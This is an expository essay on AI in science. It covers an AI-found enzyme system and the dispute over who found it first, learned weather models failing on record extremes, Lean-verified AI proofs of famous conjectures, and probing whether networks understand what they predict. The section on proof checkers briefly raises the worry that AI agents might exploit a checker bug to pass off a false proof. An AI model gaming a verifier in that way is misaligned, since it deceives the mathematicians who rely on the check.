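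Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how Anthropic asked Claude to search 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new reverse transcriptase systems. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and produced 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed the repeats while examining the DNA next to an unusual enzyme, and wrote that they were visible "by eye". Before filing its report, it counted them, checked whether any known system had something similar and looked for earlier papers.

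Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already described the system in unpublished work. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes him calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports researchers' claim that they had been studying these structures since 2022.

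Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he says he can't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the announcement suggested. Recul also reports that Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, thinks such systems do "grunt work" well if experts direct them. He pointed out that most of the paper's six authors are experienced molecular biologists.

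No one disputes that people chose which family of enzymes to search for, built the database and did the laboratory tests. It is unclear how much more they contributed, and outsiders cannot easily find out while Mestre's work remains unpublished.

If Mestre is right, people had found the system before Claude did, so the discovery didn't require Claude. Claude may still have found it independently and much faster. If he is wrong, Claude noticed something biologists had overlooked, but they might have found it later in the same DNA. Nobody yet knows what the system does. The repeats produce short pieces of RNA when the virus infects a cell, but Constantin reports that Anthropic had not shown that the enzyme is active.

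### Conditions the models have not seen

Learned models can do very well on average and still fail in unfamiliar conditions. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several learned models, including GraphCast, with the leading European physics-based model. The learned models had done better in many ordinary tests, but the physics-based model had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models tended to underestimate the severity of record heat and cold, and they did worse the further the weather went beyond the old record.

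Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness with hurricanes in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed all category 3 to 5 storms from the training data of the FourCastNet model, then tested it on category 5 storms, the strongest. The model forecast ordinary weather about as accurately as before, but it could not accurately forecast the category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean region, the model still had some success forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

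This may help explain how a learned model could predict Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening, since other storms in its training data had also strengthened rapidly. WeatherNext might do better than the older models that both studies tested. The tests on storms from 2023 and 2024 don't show whether it does, because they report averages and most storms do not break records.

AlphaFold has similar trouble with proteins that can switch between two shapes. Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues (2024) generated hundreds of thousands of predictions for such proteins. Versions of AlphaFold found both shapes for 35% of the proteins whose structures were probably in the training data, but for only one of the seven whose structures were not. The researchers concluded that some of the successes came from memorizing known structures rather than learning what makes a protein fold.

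These failures matter for Brodie's claim because the most valuable new predictions are often about things unlike anything in the data. The older method still predicted record-breaking weather better than the learned models in these tests.

### More predictions than people can test

Models can make predictions much faster than laboratories can test them, and an untested prediction is only a hypothesis. Brodie gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program. When researchers reversed its goal, it generated in six hours 40,000 molecules predicted to be toxic, some of them previously unknown. Nobody made the new molecules, so their toxicity has not been tested.

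Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on more research. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking AI output. Their research questions also shifted towards safer ones.

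These are the scientists' own estimates, and a longer list of hypotheses could contain better ideas or just more of them. Still, the survey suggests that laboratory work increasingly limits how much science gains from faster predictions. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) quotes Mihai Codreanu as saying that discovery is "still constrained" by tasks that AI may not yet do well.

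This is partly the old problem of having too many cases to test. A learned model can be used to choose which few hundred of 10^104 possible proteins to make, but researchers still have to make them.

### Relying on a prediction nobody can explain

Forecasters use WeatherNext even though nobody fully understands why it works. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend this kind of reliance for computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow. They argue that people can be justified in believing a simulation's result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

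They describe four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable. Researchers can check that the program works as intended and that its results match observations; see whether different models or assumptions lead to the same result; look at the record of past successes and failures; and ask experts. Hurricane forecasts do well by this standard because forecasters learn within days whether each forecast was right.

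Brodie is much more doubtful. In *A data science axiology*, Brodie accepts that people can use learned models successfully after checking them by other means, but warns that no technique can "prove the absence of risks let alone estimate risks in specific cases".

The first part of this warning applies to almost everything people rely on. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century with good evidence that it worked but without knowing how. He thinks accurate medical AI should be judged similarly.

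Tests can also put a likely upper limit on a model's average error rate. A model that is wrong 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of getting 300 randomly chosen cases right in a row, so a model that does this probably has an error rate below 1%. But showing in the same way that a model fails less than once in a million cases would take about three million correct predictions in a row. That isn't feasible for nuclear power plants, Brodie's example, because there have been far too few accidents to learn from or test against.

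Estimating the risk in a specific case is harder, but Brodie goes too far in ruling it out. If a weather model gives many storms a 30% chance of reaching land, forecasters can check whether about 30% of them do. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, and experimenters can check those scores too. The scores are useful, but Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) found that even some very confident predictions differed from the experimental data.

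The main difficulty in using a model's past accuracy to judge a new prediction is deciding which past cases are relevant. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1998) call this the generality problem for theories that base justified belief on reliable processes. The same forecast can be described as the result of predicting temperatures with GraphCast, predicting summer temperatures with it, or predicting record heat with it. GraphCast has been very accurate on temperatures in general and less accurate on record heat. A forecaster has to decide which of these past results to rely on before knowing whether tomorrow will be a record-hot day.

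Knowing why a model works can help forecasters decide whether to trust it in new conditions. The laws of physics still hold on a record-breaking day, which is a reason to trust a model based on them. But conventional physics-based models also contain approximations that people adjusted to fit past weather, so they can go wrong in new conditions too. Forecasters can run both a conventional model and a learned one, and treat a large disagreement between them as a warning.

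The lack of an explanation also matters less when people can check a prediction before acting on it. Protein designers can use a model that is wrong 89% of the time, because they test each design in the laboratory and discard the failures. People deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane can't test the forecast first, so they have to rely on the model's record with earlier storms.

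## Do proofs found by machines extend mathematical understanding?

Forecasters have to judge a learned model by its record, but mathematicians can check a proof completely, because each small step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. This is true whether a person or a machine found the proof. In 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, and mathematicians have been arguing about how much a proof is worth if nobody can follow it.

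### Short statements with long proofs

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the two smaller ones add up to the square of the largest, as in 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Their computer proof took up 200 terabytes. There are 2^7825 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, and although the program could reject vast numbers of them together, nobody knows a single reason that rules them all out. By contrast, one short argument gives the sum of the angles of every flat triangle.

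The four-colour theorem lies in between. It states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and looked at one with the fewest countries. Such a map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could shrink that country to nothing, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that none of its neighbours has.

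Countries with five neighbours are much harder to deal with. Appel and Haken found nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours checking that such a map could contain none of them, so no map needs five colours.

The strategy and the reason for checking each arrangement are easy to follow, but nobody has found a short explanation of why all the arrangements pass. Neil Robertson and colleagues later reduced the number to 633, still far too many to take in. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as know that it was, and that the controversy over this proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness.

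### How a proof checker works

Georges Gonthier dealt with the remaining doubts about errors in 2005 by having a program called Coq check a proof of the theorem. Lean, the checker that mathematicians used for the 2026 proofs, works in much the same way. Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. We define an even number as one that equals some number added to itself. If a = r + r and b = s + s, then a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), so a + b is even. Most people see at once that the two sides are equal, but Lean needs a chain of permitted steps, such as swapping two numbers in a sum. Once Lean accepts the result, later proofs can use it by name in a single step.

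A small part of the program, the kernel, checks each step against the rules. The check doesn't depend on how the steps were found, so an AI system can produce them by any method. The kernel could contain a bug, and Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people worried that AI agents might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an agent try this without being asked. Mathematicians guard against bugs by running several checkers written by different people. Breitner wrote one, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false result if the usual axioms of mathematics are sound.

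No checker can verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof: does the formal statement match the ordinary one, does the code compile, does it prove that exact statement, and does it exploit a bug? (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

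A correct Lean proof can also come with a wrong written proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of an OpenAI result about fluids did not correspond to the written one. In that case, readers can be sure of the theorem but may learn the wrong reason for it.

Proof checkers can also help with a proof that is too big to keep in mind. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked the Lean community to check a difficult proof of his own. He was "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my RAM", according to de Moura (2025), who created Lean. The project's leader reported that he could see only two steps ahead. The team still finished in 2022 and simplified the proof, without fully understanding all of it. Lean made up for their limited working memory by keeping track of what remained to be proved.

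### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at a million can't exceed about 550, and this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root for larger numbers.

The exact statement concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and extends to complex numbers s, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all the other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Each of these zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes up to x, and the real part determines how fast the ripple grows. A zero with real part 1/2 adds a ripple that grows roughly like x^0.5, and one with real part 0.6 would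 add a ripple that grows roughly like x^0.6. When x is 10^20, the ripple for 0.6 would be about 100 times as large as the one for 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and a more general version about related functions. He released no paper, only 175,187 files of Lean code with about 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and met all four of Buzzard's criteria. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted its statement of the hypothesis long before anyone had a proof.

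Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check the whole proof on a large computer. A person reading one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to read it.

Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a counterpart of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts as five zeros, there can be at most 20 solutions.

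Calculus can detect a polynomial's repeated zeros because the slope is also zero there. But whole numbers have no slope, so mathematicians had no obvious way to use the method for ordinary primes. Alpöge's new ideas worked in a simplified setting and led him and Claude to try theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift corresponds to one repetition. For a sum over primes up to x, Claude suggested a chain of about √x lifts, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

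The announcement's timeline starts on 6 October, so the main work seems to have taken about six weeks. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics and intends to do his best to understand the argument.

### Inside 17 million lines

Most of this long proof was not new reasoning, so its length does not show that no person could follow it. Jay reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026) that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of which are established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Le Fil IA reports in *« C'était une blague »* (2026) that Alpöge also admitted the code was full of rubbish.

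Volunteers tried deleting everything the final theorems did not use, but this would have saved only about 8%. Then, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. They also published a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. The original length is therefore a poor measure of how hard the argument is to understand. Jay estimates that the short edition corresponds to less than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but that estimate relies on Alpöge's remark that a written version came to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge later called the remark a joke.

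*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three steps:

1. Certain sums over primes stay below a limit that grows only slightly faster than the square root of x. The limit holds throughout ranges such as 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are such ranges as far out as anyone likes.
2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually cause a ripple too large for this limit, so there is no such zero.
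3. The zeros are symmetric about 1/2, so there are none on the other side either, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which combines the chains of theta lifts with other specialised tools from modern number theory. After a very early look at the proof, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it seemed to use the full power of recent work on the Langlands program, a large set of related conjectures and theorems that connect number theory with the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

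Specialists have made quick progress in explaining the easier parts. Rubinstein (2026) published a 164-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the day after the announcement and expanded it to 265 pages a day later, with help from several AI systems. It explains how the hypothesis follows from the main estimate, but the estimate itself rests on thirteen assumptions that the guide does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also omits a crucial arithmetic bound. Readers can find the missing part in Lean, but there is not yet a complete explanation of it in ordinary mathematical language.

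Alpöge's own sketch did not help much. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the sketch "reads like it was written by an insane person" and was worth taking seriously only because of the Lean version.

A readable proof isn't necessarily more reliable. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in the draft.

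### Two conjectures in computer science

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles like this one. Each guest at a party must choose one of several colours to wear, and there are rules for pairs of guests, such as "if Ann wears red, Bob wears blue". Once Ann has chosen, each guest who shares a rule with her has only one colour left. If the rules can all be satisfied at once, the puzzle is easy, because we can try each colour for Ann and follow the consequences.

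The puzzle becomes hard when a few rules have to fail. The conjecture implies that, with enough colours, no fast method can always distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold from puzzles in which at most 1% can, unless fast methods also exist for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. If the conjecture is true and those problems have no fast methods, several well-known methods for finding approximate answers are already as good as any fast method can be. For example, a host who wants to divide guests between two rooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible can quickly get within about 12% of the best arrangement, but no fast method could guarantee a better result.

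OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a formal version in Lean. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

The same release included a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8. The main paper is 199 pages long. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of new tools in OpenAI's proofs, classifies this one as a combination of existing ideas that leans towards something new. The proof places a sum over whole numbers inside a larger family of sums, where an existing technique gives a stronger result than it otherwise would. Later in October, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) built on OpenAI's work, so others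 could evidently use it.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns functions of many yes/no variables whose values always lie between 0 and 1, vary noticeably from case to case, and involve no interactions above a certain order. It states that at least one variable must often make a noticeable difference when changed alone. The size of the guaranteed difference depends on the order of the interactions and on how much the function varies, but not on the number of variables, which could be in the billions.

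A function of this kind gives the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading only a few items of its data. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum computer on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential unread item until the rest hardly matter. So for yes/no questions, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs on most random inputs.

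The startup Physical Superintelligence proved this conjecture in early November. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the startup's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using an unreleased Anthropic model. Aaronson, who had proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

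These proofs all appear to rely on human concepts. The two about the zeta function mostly use tools that people had already developed, and experts needed only weeks to understand the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The construction for unique games was new, but a specialist could recognise that it was. The systems seem to have carried human-style mathematics further than people had, by drawing on more of it and working through more of its consequences.

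That is weak evidence for Brodie's claim that learned models can escape human concepts, because these systems learned from human mathematics and wrote in a language whose library is full of human definitions. It is much better evidence that machines can solve problems people could not, since mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years.

### What is a proof for?

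In September 2026, before most of these results, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems but objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding.

Thurston held much the same view in 1994. He thought that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems. He gave an example from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon left the field, partly because his papers were hard for newcomers to learn from. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent more time explaining how he thought about them, and other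 people proved many more results.

Tao feared that AI could have a similar effect on research into fluids. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one famous problem is whether a smooth flow can ever break down. Five days before OpenAI announced its solution, Tao (2026) pointed out that the answer would hardly change weather forecasting, because scientists already know from experience how well their methods work. Much of the problem's value lay in what people would learn by solving it, and he warned that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

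De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. The comparison is fair if mathematics is a contest to settle questions. But if one purpose of a proof is to help people understand a statement by relating it to others, as Deligne told Ruelle, then a certificate that nobody has explained settles the question without providing that understanding.

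A proof can be valuable even if nobody understands why the result is true. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those are now theorems. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if the generalised hypothesis was true. Using a limit that Eric Bach worked out later, testing a 100-digit number takes at most about 106,000 short calculations. Other tests were already certain to be right, so this gain is small, but people can use the result without knowing anything about theta lifts.

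People also still want to understand a statement after they know it is true. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December. AI may do some of the explaining, since Claude helped to shorten the proof and several AI systems helped Rubinstein write his guide.

A proof's readability depends partly on how much work people put into writing it up. On the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he and his collaborators also released two results about fluids they had obtained with heavy use of AI. Tao ranked the three by how well people had "digested" them. One fluid result came with a readable proof, the other with a paper that still needed work, and the Riemann proof with only Lean code.

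Mathematicians now have a reason to skip explaining a proof, because Lean can check it without an explanation. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that researchers were using Lean to claim a theorem before explaining it properly. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", as mathematicians have traditionally done for new proofs. Hexagon, a new site where mathematicians post papers, requires contributors to disclose how much of the text an AI system wrote and how much of it they understand.

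## Does a model that predicts well understand anything?

A model can predict hurricanes or protein shapes very well and still lack other abilities that usually go with understanding, so whether it understands anything depends on how we define the word. Philosophers disagree about the definition, and researchers have begun to test whether trained networks meet several of the possible ones.

### Four accounts of understanding

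Around 1600, Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars accurately enough to predict where it would be a short time later. Johannes Kepler used these records to show that the planet's orbit is an ellipse, which let him calculate its positions from a simple shape. Isaac Newton then showed that the ellipse follows from a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun. All three could predict where Mars would be, but most people would say that Newton understood its motion best.

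The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand something when they can explain it with a theory they know how to work with, which includes being able to see roughly what the theory implies without an exact calculation. For example, someone used to Newton's theory can see at once that a planet speeds up as it falls towards the Sun. This kind of understanding belongs to the people who use a theory, so a learned model that nobody can reason with would give its users little of it, however accurate the model was.

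Stephen Grimm and others think understanding means grasping how things depend on one another, so that one can tell what would happen if something were different. If the Sun were four times as heavy, a planet on a circular orbit at the same distance would have to move twice as fast. Newton's law gives this answer, but Brahe's tables and Kepler's ellipse do not. In *A new kind of science*, Hansen and Succi (2026) report a similar complaint, that AlphaFold does not show how a protein reaches its final shape. They think researchers need to know this to treat neurological diseases.

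Other philosophers regard understanding as the ability to deal with new cases. This account is the easiest to apply to a learned model because researchers can test the model on new cases, but they have to decide how different those cases should be. A model that does well on new planets might still fail on comets and falling apples, which Newton's law also covers.

Daniel Wilkenfeld has proposed that understanding is a kind of compression. Roughly, a person understands something better if they can work out more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. Hansen and Succi value theories for a similar reason. Newton's law of gravitation contains one number that people have to measure, and it is the same for apples and the Moon. But large learned models can have more parameters than data, so they might seem to compress nothing.

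### Real but fractured

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, combines several of these ideas in an account that could apply to machines as well as people. A system understands a property of something if it meets four conditions:

1. It contains a model of the thing that is good enough for the purpose.
2. The model keeps track of the property through real regularities, not by memorising examples.
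3. Fixed links connect the model to the thing. For a network, these include the rules for turning measurements into inputs and outputs into predictions.
4. The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

A system can meet these conditions to a greater or lesser degree, and none of them requires consciousness or language.

Freeborn's clearest example is a small network that learned a kind of addition in which the numbers start again at 0 after 112, so that 110 + 5 = 2. Freeborn trained the network on 60% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got nearly all the training sums right but failed on most of the others, so it had apparently memorised the answers. Much later in training, it quite suddenly began to get nearly all the unseen sums right.

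Freeborn then looked at the scores the network gave to each possible answer. Scores from a memorised table should vary irregularly from one sum to the next. The network's scores consisted mainly of a few regular waves, as one would expect if they depended only on the total. The network has more than 400,000 parameters, far more than the number of sums, yet it followed a very short rule. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much a network has compressed.

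Another example is a network that learned the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and turning over their opponent's discs. A team led by Kenneth Li trained the network on lists of moves without showing it the board or the rules. The team then trained a probe, a small separate program, to identify what was on each square from the network's internal activity. The probe's error rate was as low as about 2%.

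A successful probe shows that the network's internal activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To test this, the team changed the activity until the probe indicated a different board. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the new board, even when no real game could have produced that board. Brodie's premise that learned models have no human concepts seems too strong in this case, at least if having a concept only requires an internal state that tracks something and guides behaviour.

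Freeborn still concludes that deep networks' understanding is usually fractured. Scientists hope to find a few principles, stated in familiar terms, that explain many different cases. Networks often learn many separate rules instead, each of which works only for some inputs. In one study, researchers found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, rather than with memorised sums or a general method.

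A model can predict well without learning a general rule, partly because a flexible network can fit its data with a patchwork of narrow rules, and training in small steps tends to find such a patchwork early. Once the errors are small, further training does little to push the network towards a more general solution. The addition network found the general rule only because its training included a penalty on large weights, which favours simpler solutions. Without the penalty, according to Freeborn, it would have kept relying on memory.

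People can also help by building in the right idea. Freeborn fitted one network directly to some of Brahe's observations of Mars. It reproduced the positions but gave no information about the shape of the orbit. A second version, restricted to ellipses, gave an orbital period of 687.05 days, close to the modern figure of 687, and a good estimate of how far the orbit departs from a circle. Freeborn acknowledges that much of the credit belongs to Kepler, because his idea that the orbit is an ellipse was built into the design.

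### What the numbers in a network stand for

Duede (2023) is more sceptical in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*. Duede accepts that a network represents something, since its inputs and outputs stand for things people can measure, but questions what the numbers in between represent. In a simple formula that predicts weight from height and age, every number has a meaning, such as how many kilograms to add for each extra centimetre. Duede calls such a formula a fine-grained model.

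Highly idealised models are at the other extreme, and most of their parts correspond to nothing in particular. In a lattice gas, for example, particles hop between the points of a grid in fixed time steps. Real molecules do not move this way, but the model reproduces the large-scale flow of fluids. Someone who read it as a detailed picture of a fluid would draw false conclusions about molecules. Duede argues that scientists have no good reason to think trained networks are any more detailed than this.

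Researchers trained a network to predict a chemical property of materials. They reported that its early layers grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers dealt with interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential chemistry. Duede objects that the researchers had assumed from the start that the layers represented chemical facts.

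Duede has a similar objection to images that highlight the pixels a network relied on. Many explanations fit the same highlights, so highlighted pixels that show an eagle's beak don't establish that the network recognises beaks. Networks often rely on accidental clues, such as the blurred backgrounds of wildlife photographs.

Duede also argues that if every unit helps represent everything, no unit has a meaning of its own. Retraining the network, or adding one example to its data, would change what every unit contributes.

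This last argument works better against reading single units than against reading a network at all. Later work on the Othello network found that a simple combination of many units gives the contents of each square, as long as the squares are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. The experiment with altered boards also tested what the network uses, which is the evidence Duede found missing elsewhere. But the researchers knew what to look for because they knew the rules of Othello. Duede's doubts are much harder to answer when a model deals with something that nobody understands yet.

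### A gas flow and a bell curve

Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025), in *Is the end of Insight in sight?*, looked for known physics in the weights of a network that predicts how a thin gas flows around rows of cylinders. The network takes a position and the ratio of the distance molecules travel between collisions to the width of a cylinder, and it predicts the gas's velocity, pressure and stresses there. The network learned from simulated flows, and its training also penalised predictions that broke basic laws of fluid motion.

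A conventional simulation divides space into cells, and each cell directly affects only its neighbours. A table of these effects, with a row and a column for each cell, has zeros in nearly every entry, and the other entries form narrow bands. Tucny and colleagues thought the network's weights might show traces of such a pattern, but the weights formed a bell curve around zero, as random numbers often do. They concluded that the network and the simulation reach the same results in largely different ways. Hansen and Succi think this is to be expected, because random-looking tables are so much more common than orderly ones that training will nearly always produce a random-looking one.

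A bell curve is weak evidence that the physics is missing, though, because it shows only how common each size of weight is. It would have revealed a table made up mostly of zeros, but not a pattern in where the weights are. Shuffling the weights within each layer would leave the curve exactly the same, but the network would almost certainly stop predicting gas flows, so the arrangement must contain some information about the gas.

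Tucny and colleagues reply that combining the layers is unlikely to reveal any order, because multiplying random tables together gives another random table. But this assumes that the weights are random, and weights can have the same bell curve as random numbers without being random. The network also takes in one position at a time, so its units need not correspond to cells in space or affect only their neighbours. Tucny and colleagues accept that this mismatch may be part of the explanation, and that they studied only one example. Probing the network's activity, as Li's team did with Othello, would be a better test.

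### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested what a trained network could learn next instead of trying to read its weights. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' next positions, even in solar systems it had not seen.

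They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics from the orbits, this should have been easy, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. But its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's predictions for each of five groups of solar systems. It found a different formula for each group, and none resembled Newton's. In three of them, the force did not depend on distance.

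Such a program always returns some formula, so these results do not mean that the network was calculating those five formulas. But the program could have found Newton's law if the predictions had followed it. When the researchers tested it on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct formula for every group.

A light planet's mass can't be inferred from its orbit around a heavy star, so the orbits alone may not have given the network enough information. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test system in the extra training. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the network did no better.

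They ran a similar test on Othello, and their results seem to contradict those of Li's team. They gave networks a few examples of new tasks whose answers depended only on the board, then checked whether the networks gave the same answer for different lists of moves that led to the same board. A network trained on Othello scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, while the same kind of network without that training scored 0.71. Another network, which had to reconstruct the board, often got squares wrong, but its errors left the same moves legal.

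Both sets of results can be right. Li's team tested whether a network stores the state of the board and uses it to predict moves, the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would use the state of the board to learn something else. A person who understood Othello could do both, but a network might do only one.

### Two positions or a hundred

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure with orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a separate label. The network started training with no information about which bins were next to each other, and it learned only a rough map of them. The map was not accurate enough for the network to work out distances, which it needed to work out forces.

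Liu and colleagues instead gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it would learn to cope with small errors. They varied how many past positions the network could see, and used probes to look in its activity for the force on the planet and the measurements that define the planet's ellipse. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in each the probes accounted for.

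| Past positions the network could see | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

The network given two positions contained an almost exact version of Newton's force. The network given a hundred contained Kepler's ellipse instead of Newton's deeper theory, yet it predicted better because an ellipse that fits many points is less sensitive to errors.

However, restricting the network to two positions gave it a strong hint. Suppose a planet moves along a line from 10 to 12. Without any force, it would reach 14 next. If it only reaches 13.5, the force has shifted it by 0.5. A network given only the 10 and the 12 has little to learn except the effect of the force. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need no more. All their orbits also had the same strength of gravity, so the network never had to infer how heavy a star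 was.

The experiment shows that an ordinary network can represent Newton's force under the right conditions, but it is weaker evidence that a network could discover an unknown law. Liu and colleagues point out that their network does not produce an equation, and that a probe can find only what researchers already know to look for.

### Changing the conditions

If understanding means grasping dependencies, researchers can also test for it by changing something and checking whether a model's predictions change correctly. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with six video-generating models that they trained to show how an object hanging from a ceiling swings during an earthquake. The training rewarded realistic video and contained no equations of motion.

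The best of the six, Wan, also predicted the motion accurately for new patterns of shaking, new objects and new scenes. In a harder test, someone released the object at an angle of 60 degrees and let it swing. Five models followed the true motion when given the first two seconds of it. Only Wan could do so from a single image, and it succeeded in three of four training runs. Tests like these can show whether a model responds correctly to new conditions, but not how it does so.

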